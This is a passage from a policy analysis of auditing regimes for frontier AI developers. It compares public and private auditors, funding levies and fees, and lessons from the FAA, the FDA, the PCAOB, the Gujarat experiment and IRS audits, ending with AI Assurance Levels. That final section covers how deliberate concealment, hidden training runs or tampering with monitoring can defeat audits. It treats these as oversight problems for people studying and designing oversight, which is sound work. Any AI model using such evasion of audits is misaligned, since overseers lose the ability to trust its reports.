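| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Auditor the developer chooses | Receives a redacted report | Yearly | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Licensed IVO | Licenses IVOs and can order extra assessments | At least every six months | In committee |
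| Joint Commitment | Auditor the developer chooses | Agreed the first deadlines | Not fixed | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Tests the models | Before release and after major changes | In committee |

### Does private auditing save public money?

Using private auditors moves spending out of the public budget, but the saving may be smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, a public office that handled five audits a year cost $17.5 million, of which $15 million was fixed. If private firms take over all five audits but the office keeps the experts it needs to judge their work, administrative costs (A) fall by only $2.5 million, before any extra cost of licensing. At $2 million each, the private audits would add $10 million to compliance costs (C).

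A government that wants to save more has to cut the fixed cost, which means losing the people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. The saving grows with the number of audits, and with 40 a year, handing them to private auditors would save up to $20 million. This supports the view that private auditors suit industries with many audits. It also means the budget argument for them is rather weak in an industry with about six large developers.

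The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have expected supervision to be expensive at first. Their June draft included $100 million a year for the federal testing center and also relied on licensed private auditors to check each large developer every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The $100 million is an upper limit on the cost of supervision because some of it was for the center's other duties.

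Failed audits can cancel the saving from using licensed auditors. In the table of invented costs, licensed auditors save the treasury $8 million a year compared with government testing. If they also raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion bill for taxpayers by more than 0.8 percentage points, the public budget is worse off on average.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) experience with Boeing shows how badly delegation can go. FAA officials are heavily involved in aircraft certification, but the agency has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen officials oversaw roughly 1,500 employees doing this work. While the 737 MAX was being certified, Boeing made MCAS, a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down, more powerful. Investigators later found that the FAA had not properly understood the system. MCAS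 contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Delegation had saved the FAA a lot of money. The agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that bringing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But by January 2020, Boeing put its costs from the grounding of the MAX at almost $19 billion. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft before letting it fly again, about a year's work for 30 people. Boeing and its investors bore most of the financial loss, taxpayers paid for the review, and the passengers and crews in the crashes died.

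The FAA should not necessarily have done everything itself. If the $1.8 billion were a yearly cost, Boeing's losses would equal about ten years of it, and officials might have missed the fault too. Having enough experts to examine the few systems that could bring down an aircraft would have been a much cheaper remedy. Boeing's employees were also checking their own company's work, so the case is better evidence about self-reporting than about independent auditors. For independent auditors, it is mainly a warning about supervision, because officials who rely on someone else's checks can lose track of what they don't know.

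The public could bear a larger share of the costs of an AI disaster than it did with Boeing, which was able to pay for most of the damage, because a smaller developer might go bankrupt first. The FRONTIER Act would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity should keep insurance costs and fees down, and without it some firms might refuse the work. But victims of a merely careless assessment would get nothing from the IVO.

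### Staff and speed

The usual objection to public testing, that governments lack the staff and react too slowly, has a good deal of truth in it. At the $642,000 per worker in the NIST budget request, an office of 200 people would cost about $128 million a year, nearly 13 times what the American testing center receives. Britain has recruited specialists for its institute, but this took a budget several times the American center's and a willingness to fund the institute for years.

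Gottheimer makes the opposite complaint, that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Both complaints can be right, but clearances help only with tests that use classified information, which are a small part of an audit.

Gottheimer's bill deals with slow officials by letting the developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects developers from an endless queue, but it turns a staff shortage into missing reviews. In the earlier queueing model, with monthly capacity s and monthly arrivals a, the share of files still unfinished after t months is

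e^(−(s − a)t)

With the same invented values as before, five for s and four for a, about 14% of models would not have a completed review by the end of a 60-day limit. If the office lost a tenth of its capacity, the share would rise to 37%. A hiring freeze would be enough to cause this, even if Congress never voted to weaken oversight.

Even a review that finishes on time could be costly if it delays the model's release. Under the earlier assumptions about lost sales, a 30-day delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $137 million in profit, and the industry as a whole about $27 million after counting rivals' gains. Both figures exceed the invented $10 million cost of public testing. The developer could avoid much of the loss by giving the NSA a nearly finished model and preparing the release during the review, but the agency would then have to check that later changes to the model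 didn't affect its findings. Continuing assessment by an IVO has an advantage here because the assessors already know the company when a new model arrives.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further than Gottheimer. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, would require high-risk systems to be proven safe in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Such facilities would protect secrets well but raise A considerably. Fees from AI companies would pay for them.

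### A small pool of auditors

Public and private auditors have to recruit from the same group of people, which seems to be small. The best-known specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are small organizations. There appears to be no official count of qualified frontier auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others out of the market.

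Stein and colleagues assume gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to 12 auditors. If the six signatories of the Joint Commitment each wanted cyber, biological and chemical risks examined at the same time, the audits would need as many as 216 people, about twice the technical staff that Britain's institute reported in July. Spreading the audits over a year would reduce the number, but common deadlines make that harder, and Illinois's first audits will also fall due together.

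A shortage of auditors raises prices because developers with a legal duty to hire one can't go without. Suppose six developers each need 5,000 hours a year, but the 15 qualified people available can supply only 22,500 hours in total. If competition pushes the hourly rate from $395 to $600, the developers pay about $4.6 million more for the same amount of auditing. At first, the increase just transfers money from developers to auditors. It harms oversight if the higher pay draws experts away from public institutes or developers' own safety teams.

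The 7,500-hour shortfall affects quality, because auditors could respond by cutting each audit by a quarter or by filling the gap with people who have never tested a frontier model. It may also leave auditors less independent than it first appears. An auditor with only two or three possible clients can't easily risk losing one, even if a developer that dislikes its questions has few other auditors to choose from.

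Higher pay should attract more people eventually, but experience with frontier models takes time to acquire, and most people who have it work at the companies that need auditing. In the meantime, regimes can save specialists for dangerous-capability tests and have accountants and security consultants check whether a company followed its own procedures. The FRONTIER Act would allow an IVO to subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, so one biology team could work for several IVOs.

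Some developers' plans would use up more of the supply of evaluators. Anthropic has promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators who work inside a company all year will probably notice more than visitors do, but they will be unavailable to audit other companies and may come to see things as the company's employees do.

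Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare, while the Joint Commitment's signatories had four weeks' notice of their deadline to hire an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company that can't find an experienced auditor by 31 December could therefore hire an inexperienced one and still keep its promise.

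## Who should pay

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment will choose and pay their own auditors. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, is normal in private auditing, and Illinois has adopted it. Someone must also pay the officials who license auditors, read reports and run tests. Governments can fund that work from taxes, a charge for each task or a yearly levy on the industry. The sums are small for a large developer, but the payment arrangement can affect how thorough the checks are.

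### Taxes, charges and levies

Under general taxation, the legislature sets the regulator's funding, and people contribute according to what they earn and spend, whether or not they have anything to do with AI. Developers get government tests for free, so they have no financial reason to avoid them and may even submit models that hardly need testing. The regulator doesn't depend on the industry for money, but it has to compete with schools and hospitals in every budget. If nothing goes wrong for a few years, legislators may see that as a reason to cut its funding.

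Under a per-task charge, the agency sets a price for each test or review, and the developer that causes the work pays it. This gives developers a reason to submit only models that need checking. If the tests are compulsory, it also gives them a reason to release fewer models, or to save up several changes and submit them together.

Per-task charges work poorly for an office whose costs are mostly fixed. The hypothetical office described earlier has fixed costs of $15 million a year and spends another $500,000 on each audit. If it charges only $500,000 per audit, five audits bring in $2.5 million, and someone else must pay the $15 million in fixed costs. If it instead charges $3.5 million, the average cost across five audits, and one developer postpones a model, its income falls by $3.5 million but its costs fall by only $500,000. To break even with four audits, it would have to raise the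 price to $4.25 million, which might persuade another developer to wait.

A yearly levy avoids this problem. The agency adds up its costs and divides them among the firms it oversees, so a developer's bill doesn't depend directly on how often anyone tests its models. But an agency that can pass on all its costs has little reason to keep them down, and firms will argue about how to divide the total. The hypothetical office might do best to combine the two, with a levy to cover the $15 million and a charge of $500,000 per audit.

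### What American AI laws charge

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Under Secretary collect only enough from large frontier developers to cover the cost of their disclosure statements, which list company names, addresses, major owners and contact people. If handling the statements took two employees at NIST's $203,000 each for pay and benefits, the fees would total about $400,000 a year. Taxpayers would pay for the rest of the office's work, including licensing IVOs and reading incident reports.

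The developer would presumably also pay for any extra assessment the Under Secretary ordered, so officials short of money might order one when a quick check by their own staff would be enough.

New York's approach is much broader. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, the Department of Financial Services must charge large frontier developers for "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. California's law has no matching disclosure filing, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so developers don't face the same registration and payment there.

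The levy pays for the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) within the department, which will register developers and receive their reports. A separate centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If it does reviews that DIGIT would otherwise have to do, donors will in effect reduce developers' bills. It is less clear whether the state could charge developers for the centre's work once that money runs out.

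The levy will probably be modest at first. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that DIGIT had just made its first full-time appointment, with more staff to follow. The department's then superintendent, Harris (2025), testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that it had more than 60 people working on cryptocurrency. An AI team of 60 would cost about $12 million a year at NIST's rate for pay and benefits.

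Developers must pay "pro rata" shares, but the law doesn't define the term. The table shows three ways to divide $12 million among six hypothetical developers. The two technology groups each have revenue of $300 billion and release two models a year, the two specialists each have revenue of $50 billion and release five, and the two newcomers each have revenue of $1 billion and release one.

| Way of dividing $12 million | Each technology group | Each specialist | Each newcomer |
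|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| By revenue | $5.1m | $0.9m | $0.02m |
| By models released | $1.5m | $3.8m | $0.8m |

Splitting the cost equally is simple, but it takes 0.2% of a newcomer's revenue and less than 0.001% of a technology group's. Splitting it by revenue is easier on newcomers, but it makes technology groups pay according to their sales of advertising or phones. Splitting it by the number of models released probably best reflects the work each company causes, but it discourages frequent small releases, which may be safer than rare large ones.

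The New York State Department of Financial Services already has a method for charging banks. Its *Banking Division Assessments* (2020) sets out the basis on which the superintendent divides the cost of supervising them, in whatever proportions seem "just and reasonable". The AI law allows DIGIT to make its own rules. National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* reminded developers about the payments in November 2026 but gave no rate or formula. The state should publish one before it sends the first bills, because Europe has already had trouble with an unclear method.

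### Fee systems with a record

The EU funds supervision under its Digital Services Act, which regulates the largest online platforms and search engines, by charging the companies a levy. The European Commission divides its costs among them based on each service's average monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). A company's fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. The first year's fees were meant to raise about €45 million. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Under the cap, a company can be charged that much only if its net income is at least €22 billion.

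Because the cap depends on profit, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta and TikTok objected that profitable companies carried an unfair share, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). In an invented example, supervision costs €50 million and five platforms have equal numbers of users, so each would owe €10 million. If two make losses and the other three cover the gap, those three owe about €16.7 million each.

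The same cap would work badly for frontier AI. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year while training some of the most capable models, so it could pay nothing and leave Google to cover much of the cost of supervising it. A cap based on revenue or on AI development spending would avoid that.

On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The judges accepted that the companies had to pay a fee, but ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act rather than in the individual fee decisions. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

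The court temporarily kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had up to 12 months after the judgments became final to correct the method and issue new decisions, and the companies got no refund in the meantime. TikTok welcomed the ruling and said it would follow the new delegated act closely. The lawsuit created legal work for both sides over a step that the Commission could have got right at the start.

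American drug-review fees are much larger. Since 1992, companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help fund its reviews of new medicines. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved product covered by the fee programme. The yearly fees are meant to raise 80% of the money and the application fees 20%, because the number of applications is hard to predict. Small companies can have the fee for their first application waived.

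The fees made reviews faster. In 2002, the US General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, reported that the median approval time for standard drug applications had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But the Office found that the FDA had cut staff in some of its other work, partly because the law required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug reviews. A government that charges for AI reviews could likewise end up with a well-funded review team and too few people to investigate incidents.

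Drug companies also gained influence over what the FDA did with the money. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated targets for how quickly the agency will review applications. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines would be to blame rather than the fees, but the industry got the deadlines in return for the fees.

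The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies in proportion to their market value, with an exemption for the smallest. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the board's budget, which gives an outside agency a reason to question its costs. The board's chair was earning about $673,000 a year, far more than the head of an ordinary federal agency. For 2026, the Commission approved big pay cuts and a budget of about $362 million, down from about $400 million in 2025.

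The levy didn't protect the board from politics, either. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the Commission, although the Senate later dropped the plan. Companies also still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2024, the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The inspectors select many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, paying for a strong overseer doesn't remove the problems that arise when companies pay their own auditors.

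### When the developer pays its auditor

Under an auditee-pays model, the developer agrees on a fee with the auditor and pays all of it. For the yearly compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would prohibit either party from having a financial interest in the other, and would prohibit the developer from making any payment, or its size, depend on the results. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding.

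A ban on payment by results stops the crudest kind of pressure, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. Let π be the auditor's yearly profit from a client and T the number of years it expects to keep that client. Reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing the client by q, so honesty costs the auditor about qπT. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a chance d that someone finds out, and the auditor then loses L in fines and lost business. Honesty is the better financial choice only if

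dL > qπT

Suppose an auditor makes $400,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years, and that an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by one half (all figures are invented). Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million in expected income. If a dishonest report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor must stand to lose more than $20 million on discovery for honesty to be the better financial choice. A small firm might not be worth that much. If re-checks raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a loss of just over $2 million is enough.

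Many auditors would be honest anyway, and a reputation for strictness can attract clients who want to convince the public. But a government can still change three terms in the formula. It can raise d by checking the auditors' work, raise L with fines and the loss of a licence, and lower q by making it hard for a developer to dismiss its auditor, for example by requiring a fixed three-year term.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may become rubber stamps, consciously or not. They want research on other sources of funding, including insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and business customers, but don't recommend one. Philanthropy and payments from developers currently support most organizations that assess frontier models.

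Changing who pays for audits won't make auditors independent if developers still control access. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need developers' cooperation to test future models, so evaluators may soften their criticism even if they take no money from the company. Independently funded auditors therefore also need a legal right to see the evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

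The best evidence on making companies pay for their own audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factories chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, which was often too low to cover proper measurements.

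The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work. Soon after the audits, technicians repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

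Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made up or adjusted the numbers. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

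The factories in the reformed system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, a modest average change given how widely emissions varied between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. The drop in emissions matters because more honest reports would be much less useful if companies didn't respond to them.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. In the formula, random assignment brought q close to zero, and the repeated measurements raised d. The higher fee may have helped simply because auditors could afford to take the measurements.

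### A pool for six developers

An agency or independent board would run a similar fund for frontier AI. It would set the fee for each audit and collect contributions from developers, perhaps in proportion to revenue. It would also choose and pay the auditors and arrange for someone to re-check part of their work. Six audits at $2 million each, plus another 20% for re-checks, would cost $14.4 million a year (again with invented figures), or $2.4 million each if six developers shared the cost equally. Auditors would have an incentive to be accurate and would gain nothing by pleasing the developer.

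Random assignment is harder with few auditors. If only three firms can test for biological risks and one of them already advises a rival developer, the fund has two to choose from. Each new auditor must also learn how the company works, and more people see its secrets. Assigning auditors for three years would reduce both problems and still prevent the developer from dismissing a critical auditor. The fund would then have to guard against auditors who grow too friendly with the company.

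Re-checks also need a different design from the one used in Gujarat, where the researchers could compare many auditors across hundreds of factories. With six developers and a one in five chance of a re-check each year, a developer has about a 33% chance of going five years without one (0.8^5). It would be better to re-check a fifth of the claims in every audit, which takes about the same amount of work as fully re-checking one audit in five. Suppose an audit covers 200 claims and wrongly approves five of them. Re-checking 40 claims at random would catch at least one of the five about two thirds of the time, while a full re-check of one audit in five would reach that audit only 20% of the time. If the audit wrongly approves only one claim, the advantage disappears, because either method has a 20% chance of finding it.

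The findings from Gujarat apply best to factual claims and compliance audits, where a second team can rerun a set of tests, compare the logs with the published score, or confirm that a named manager approved a release. They apply much less to the broader judgements that IVOs would make, which often can't be re-checked the way smoke from a chimney can be re-measured. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate, and a fund that paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion would encourage them to guess what the other expert would say.

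The fund would also be the only buyer of audits. If it set the fee too low, the best evaluators would work for developers instead, and the audits would get worse. Too high a fee would leave auditors with no reason to find cheaper methods. The fund could invite auditors to bid for the work, but it would have to judge bids on quality as well as price. Otherwise, it would bring back the underpriced audits that Gujarat had before the experiment.

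For frontier AI, a pool for compliance audits still looks better than the auditee-pays model. Auditors with so few possible clients are under strong pressure to keep them, and a pool is easier to run when there are few audits. Illinois or Congress could start with a simpler version in which developers still pay but a public body chooses the auditor and sets the fee.

### Insurers and customers

An insurer could pay for the audit before deciding whether to cover a developer. The insurer and the auditor would agree on the fee, and developers would pay for it through their premiums. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. An insurer could also charge a careful developer less, which neither an equal levy nor one based on revenue would do.

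However, the insurer cares only about the losses it covers. Suppose a policy pays out at most $500 million and a disaster would cause $10 billion in damage. An audit that reduced the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the insurer $500,000 a year on average and save society $10 million. The insurer would refuse to pay $2 million for that audit, even though it would be worth five times that to society. Insurers may therefore do well at pricing ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, but give too little attention to catastrophes.

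A rich developer could also go without insurance unless the law required it, and insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude these risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. Even a willing insurer has little record of AI disasters to base a premium on, and it may want to keep the audit findings from its competitors. Insurance looks like a useful extra source of demand for audits, but a poor way to pay for the main ones.

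Business customers could pay too. Before adopting a model, a group of banks or hospitals might hire an auditor to look for faults that could hurt them. But each would prefer to let the others pay and then read the report. They would also have little reason to fund tests for harm to people who aren't their customers, such as tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Should developers pay for their regulator?

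The first argument for cost recovery is the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. Developers earn money from frontier models, and people who never use those models shouldn't subsidize them. If developers pay, the price of AI services will include at least part of the cost of keeping them safe. Fees also avoid the extra cost of raising taxes, which is why full cost recovery gives administrative cost (A) and compliance cost (C) equal weight in the earlier formula.

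Britain's Health and Safety Executive has applied the principle more strictly. Since 2012, it has charged companies by the hour for its work when an inspector finds a serious breach of the law, and charged other companies nothing. This rewards good behaviour, but it also gives the agency a financial reason to find breaches. An official review in 2014 warned that the charges were damaging its reputation for impartiality. An AI regulator that relied on such charges would face the same suspicion whenever it criticized a developer.

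Supporters of levies also expect them to provide stable funding, though a levy provides enough money only if politicians let the agency collect and spend it. New York's experience partly supports their view. Industry pays for the state's whole Department of Financial Services, which gets nothing from the General Fund. The department hired more than 25 experts to regulate the companies that manage prescription drug benefits, in addition to its cryptocurrency team. But when Harris became superintendent in 2021, the department was short of money and staff and had years-old backlogs, even though it could charge the companies it regulated.

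A levy can also fund work other than supervision. Harris told legislators that the state had used some of the department's levy revenue for other insurance-related programmes, including firefighter training, newborn health screenings and free vaccinations for children. These have little to do with supervising insurers, even if they are good causes, and people who buy insurance probably end up paying for them. The AI law limits its levy to the cost of administering the law, which should prevent such spending. But it doesn't cap the total, and "indirect costs" could include a generous share of the department's rent and management.

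Relying on industry funding is more dangerous for an AI regulator than for a banking regulator. The department regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, so no single bank can do much damage to its budget. If New York split its AI levy among developers in proportion to revenue, the two technology groups in the table would pay about 85% of it. They couldn't lawfully refuse to pay, but they could lobby against the budget, challenge the method in court or threaten to withdraw their models from the state. If the six developers paid equal shares and one left, each of the others would pay 20% more.

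There is also a fair argument that the public should pay for what benefits everyone. A test that prevents a cyberattack protects even people who have never bought an AI service, and an agency funded by taxes may be more likely to put the public's interests first. Some of the work has little to do with supervising the companies that would pay the levy. The American testing center, for example, also studies Chinese models and general progress in AI, and it would be hard to justify charging OpenAI for that.

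The polluter-pays argument is stronger for supervision itself, because developers' products create the need for it. Developers could reasonably pay for registration, audits and the review of their reports, while taxes pay for research, foreign models and emergency work. The legislature could approve the budget each year, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the accounting board, and the agency could publish its costs and the formula for each developer's share before billing them.

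The usual risk with such a division is that legislators cut the public part once the fees arrive. To prevent this, American drug law lets the FDA collect its fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set minimum. An AI levy could carry the same condition.

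## How much scrutiny, and for which developers

Once a government has decided who checks frontier models and who pays, it still has to decide how thorough the checks should be and which developers must undergo them. Checks can range from a few weeks of tests to a permanent team of auditors inside the company. In deciding both thoroughness and coverage, the government has to compare the harm that checks prevent with what they cost.

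### How deep to go

Let x be the amount of scrutiny a developer gets, and H(x) the harm that society can expect from its models in a year. More scrutiny should lower H, but it raises administrative cost (A) and compliance cost (C). If λ is the cost to society of a tax dollar, as before, the best amount of scrutiny makes this total as small as possible:

H(x) + λA(x) + C(x)

The total stops falling when one more step of scrutiny prevents only as much harm as it costs:

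harm averted by the next step = λ × extra A + extra C

Suppose the next step costs the government $1 million and the developer $4 million (invented figures), and λ is 1.3. The weighted cost is $5.3 million, so the step is worth taking if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.53 percentage points.

Economists have derived almost the same rule for tax collection. Keen and Slemrod (2016), in *Optimal Tax Administration*, model a typical taxpayer who decides how much to earn and how much income to hide, and a government that decides how strictly to enforce the tax. In the notation used here, enforcement is at its best level when

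λ × extra revenue = λ × extra A + extra C

The costs are the same as in the safety rule, but the benefit is different. Extra revenue has a weight of λ because it can replace other taxes. Harm averted normally has a weight of 1, except for any part of the damage that taxpayers would have covered.

A tax authority shouldn't try to collect as much as possible after paying its own staff, because that would ignore what enforcement costs taxpayers. An AI office would make the same mistake if it kept asking developers questions for as long as the answers were worth its officials' time, without counting the developers' time. A tax authority also shouldn't try to catch every evader, since finding the last one would cost more than the tax owed. Likewise, an AI office shouldn't try to find every safety fault, though a fault that could kill thousands of people justifies a much longer search.

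Keen and Slemrod apply their rule to rough American figures. With administrative costs of 0.6% of revenue, compliance costs of about 11% and a λ of 1.2, enforcement is about right if increasing it by 10% would raise revenue by about 1%. If revenue would rise by more than that, the government should enforce more strictly.

Creedy (2016), in *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, adds the possibility that people respond to stricter enforcement by working less as well as by hiding less income. A developer might likewise drop a useful model in response to stricter checks, and the lost value of that model should count as a cost of making the checks stricter.

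The benefit of a safety audit is harder to measure than that of a tax audit. An auditor who finds $10,000 of unpaid tax has raised $10,000. A safety auditor who finds a weak safeguard may have prevented a disaster or fixed a flaw that nobody would ever have exploited. The benefit is the fall in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm, and nobody knows either number.

### What tax audits return

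Tax audits are still the best-measured example of what closer checking achieves. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) studied in-person audits of individual Americans' tax returns for 2010 to 2014. They matched logs of auditors' hours on each case with the internal accounts of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Wages for those hours made up only 20% of the cost of an audit. The rest went on management, benefits, buildings, technology and paid time away from cases.

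They then used a 40% fall in audits over the period to estimate how much additional audits would raise. Revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same during the cuts, so the IRS had evidently not been dropping its least productive audits first. About 27% of the costs would not rise in a major expansion, so an additional audit would cost less than the average one. Finally, they followed people whom the IRS had picked at random for an audit, who paid more tax for at least 14 years afterwards. This extra tax was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised.

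| Taxpayer's income | Average audit: first revenue per $1 spent | Additional audit: first revenue per $1 | Additional audit: with later years' tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | A little over $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | About $3 | About $12.50 |
| Top 1% | $4.25 | $5.82 | Too uncertain to say |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.62 | Too uncertain to say |

The published version, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), reports the same returns of more than $12 for high earners and $5 for the bottom half.

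The study also counts the burden on the taxpayer. An earlier IRS survey put the value of taxpayers' time, professional help and other trouble at $3,198 per audit, compared with $6,418 spent by the government. Boning and colleagues therefore add 50 cents of burden for each dollar of government spending, and assume that the ratio is the same at every income. If R is the revenue from an audit, each dollar the government has left over costs taxpayers

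(R + C) / (R − A)

Audits of people between the 90th and 99th income percentiles cost those taxpayers (12.48 + 0.50) / (12.48 − 1), or $1.13, per dollar of net revenue raised. For people between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the cost is $1.40. Raising tax rates on high earners typically costs them $1.50 to $2 per dollar raised, so auditing more high earners looks like a cheaper way to raise money. The estimate of the burden on taxpayers is crude, but for the top 0.1% it could be 50 times too low without changing that conclusion.

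Audits of the richest taxpayers cost almost three times as much as audits in the bottom half, but they were still the best value. That supports concentrating audits on the largest AI developers, if risk rises with a developer's size as unpaid tax rises with income. Most of the benefit of the tax audits came after they ended. If AI audits work the same way, counting only the faults they find will understate their value, because a developer that expects the auditors to return may test more carefully for years.

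The burden ratio is less useful for AI because a developer that hires its own auditor pays for nearly all of the work, whereas IRS staff do most of the work in a tax audit. No one could repeat the study for AI either, since there are only a handful of large developers and, so far, no record of disasters to compare. A regulator could at least measure an intermediate outcome, such as the share of a developer's published test results that a second team can reproduce.

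### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which can serve as the steps in the depth rule.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, and rely heavily on what the company tells them | Abilities that take skill to bring out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
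| AAL-2 | Spend months rerunning some of the company's tests, reading its decision records and interviewing staff | Problems in systems they didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Stay for years, with full access to models and decisions and constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Verify everything continuously, using several separate teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

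Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. The figure for AAL-4 looks too low, given the number of teams and the government involvement it would probably need. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The hypothetical 5,000-hour audit discussed earlier is roughly an AAL-2 audit.

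Suppose, with invented figures, that the first three levels cost $1 million, $3 million and $10 million a year, including the developer's own staff time, and that developers pay the full cost. The levels catch 40%, 60% and 70% of serious faults. A serious fault arises one year in 20, and missing it costs society $1 billion. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 then prevents another $10 million of harm a year on average, for an extra $2 million. Moving on to AAL-3 prevents only $5 million more, for an extra $7 million. The regulator should therefore stop at AAL-2.

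AAL-3 as a whole would prevent $35 million of harm for $10 million, but the cheaper levels would achieve most of that benefit. With any large safety programme, it is easy to look only at the total benefit and miss that the last part of the spending can add very little.

The step-by-step rule works only if each step adds less than the one before, and deception may break that pattern. If a developer is determined to hide a problem, the three levels might catch 5%, 6% and 60% of faults. The step to AAL-2 would then prevent only $0.5 million of harm for $2 million, so a regulator following the rule would stop at AAL-1, even though AAL-3 would prevent $27.5 million more harm for an extra $9 million. Comparing all the levels is safer than considering only the next one.

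The depth of an audit can also vary within one company. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels for the most worrying risks and for cases where a company has strong reasons to cut corners. A regulator could therefore require an AAL-2 audit of how a developer protects its model weights from theft, and an AAL-1 audit of everything else.

### Which developers to cover

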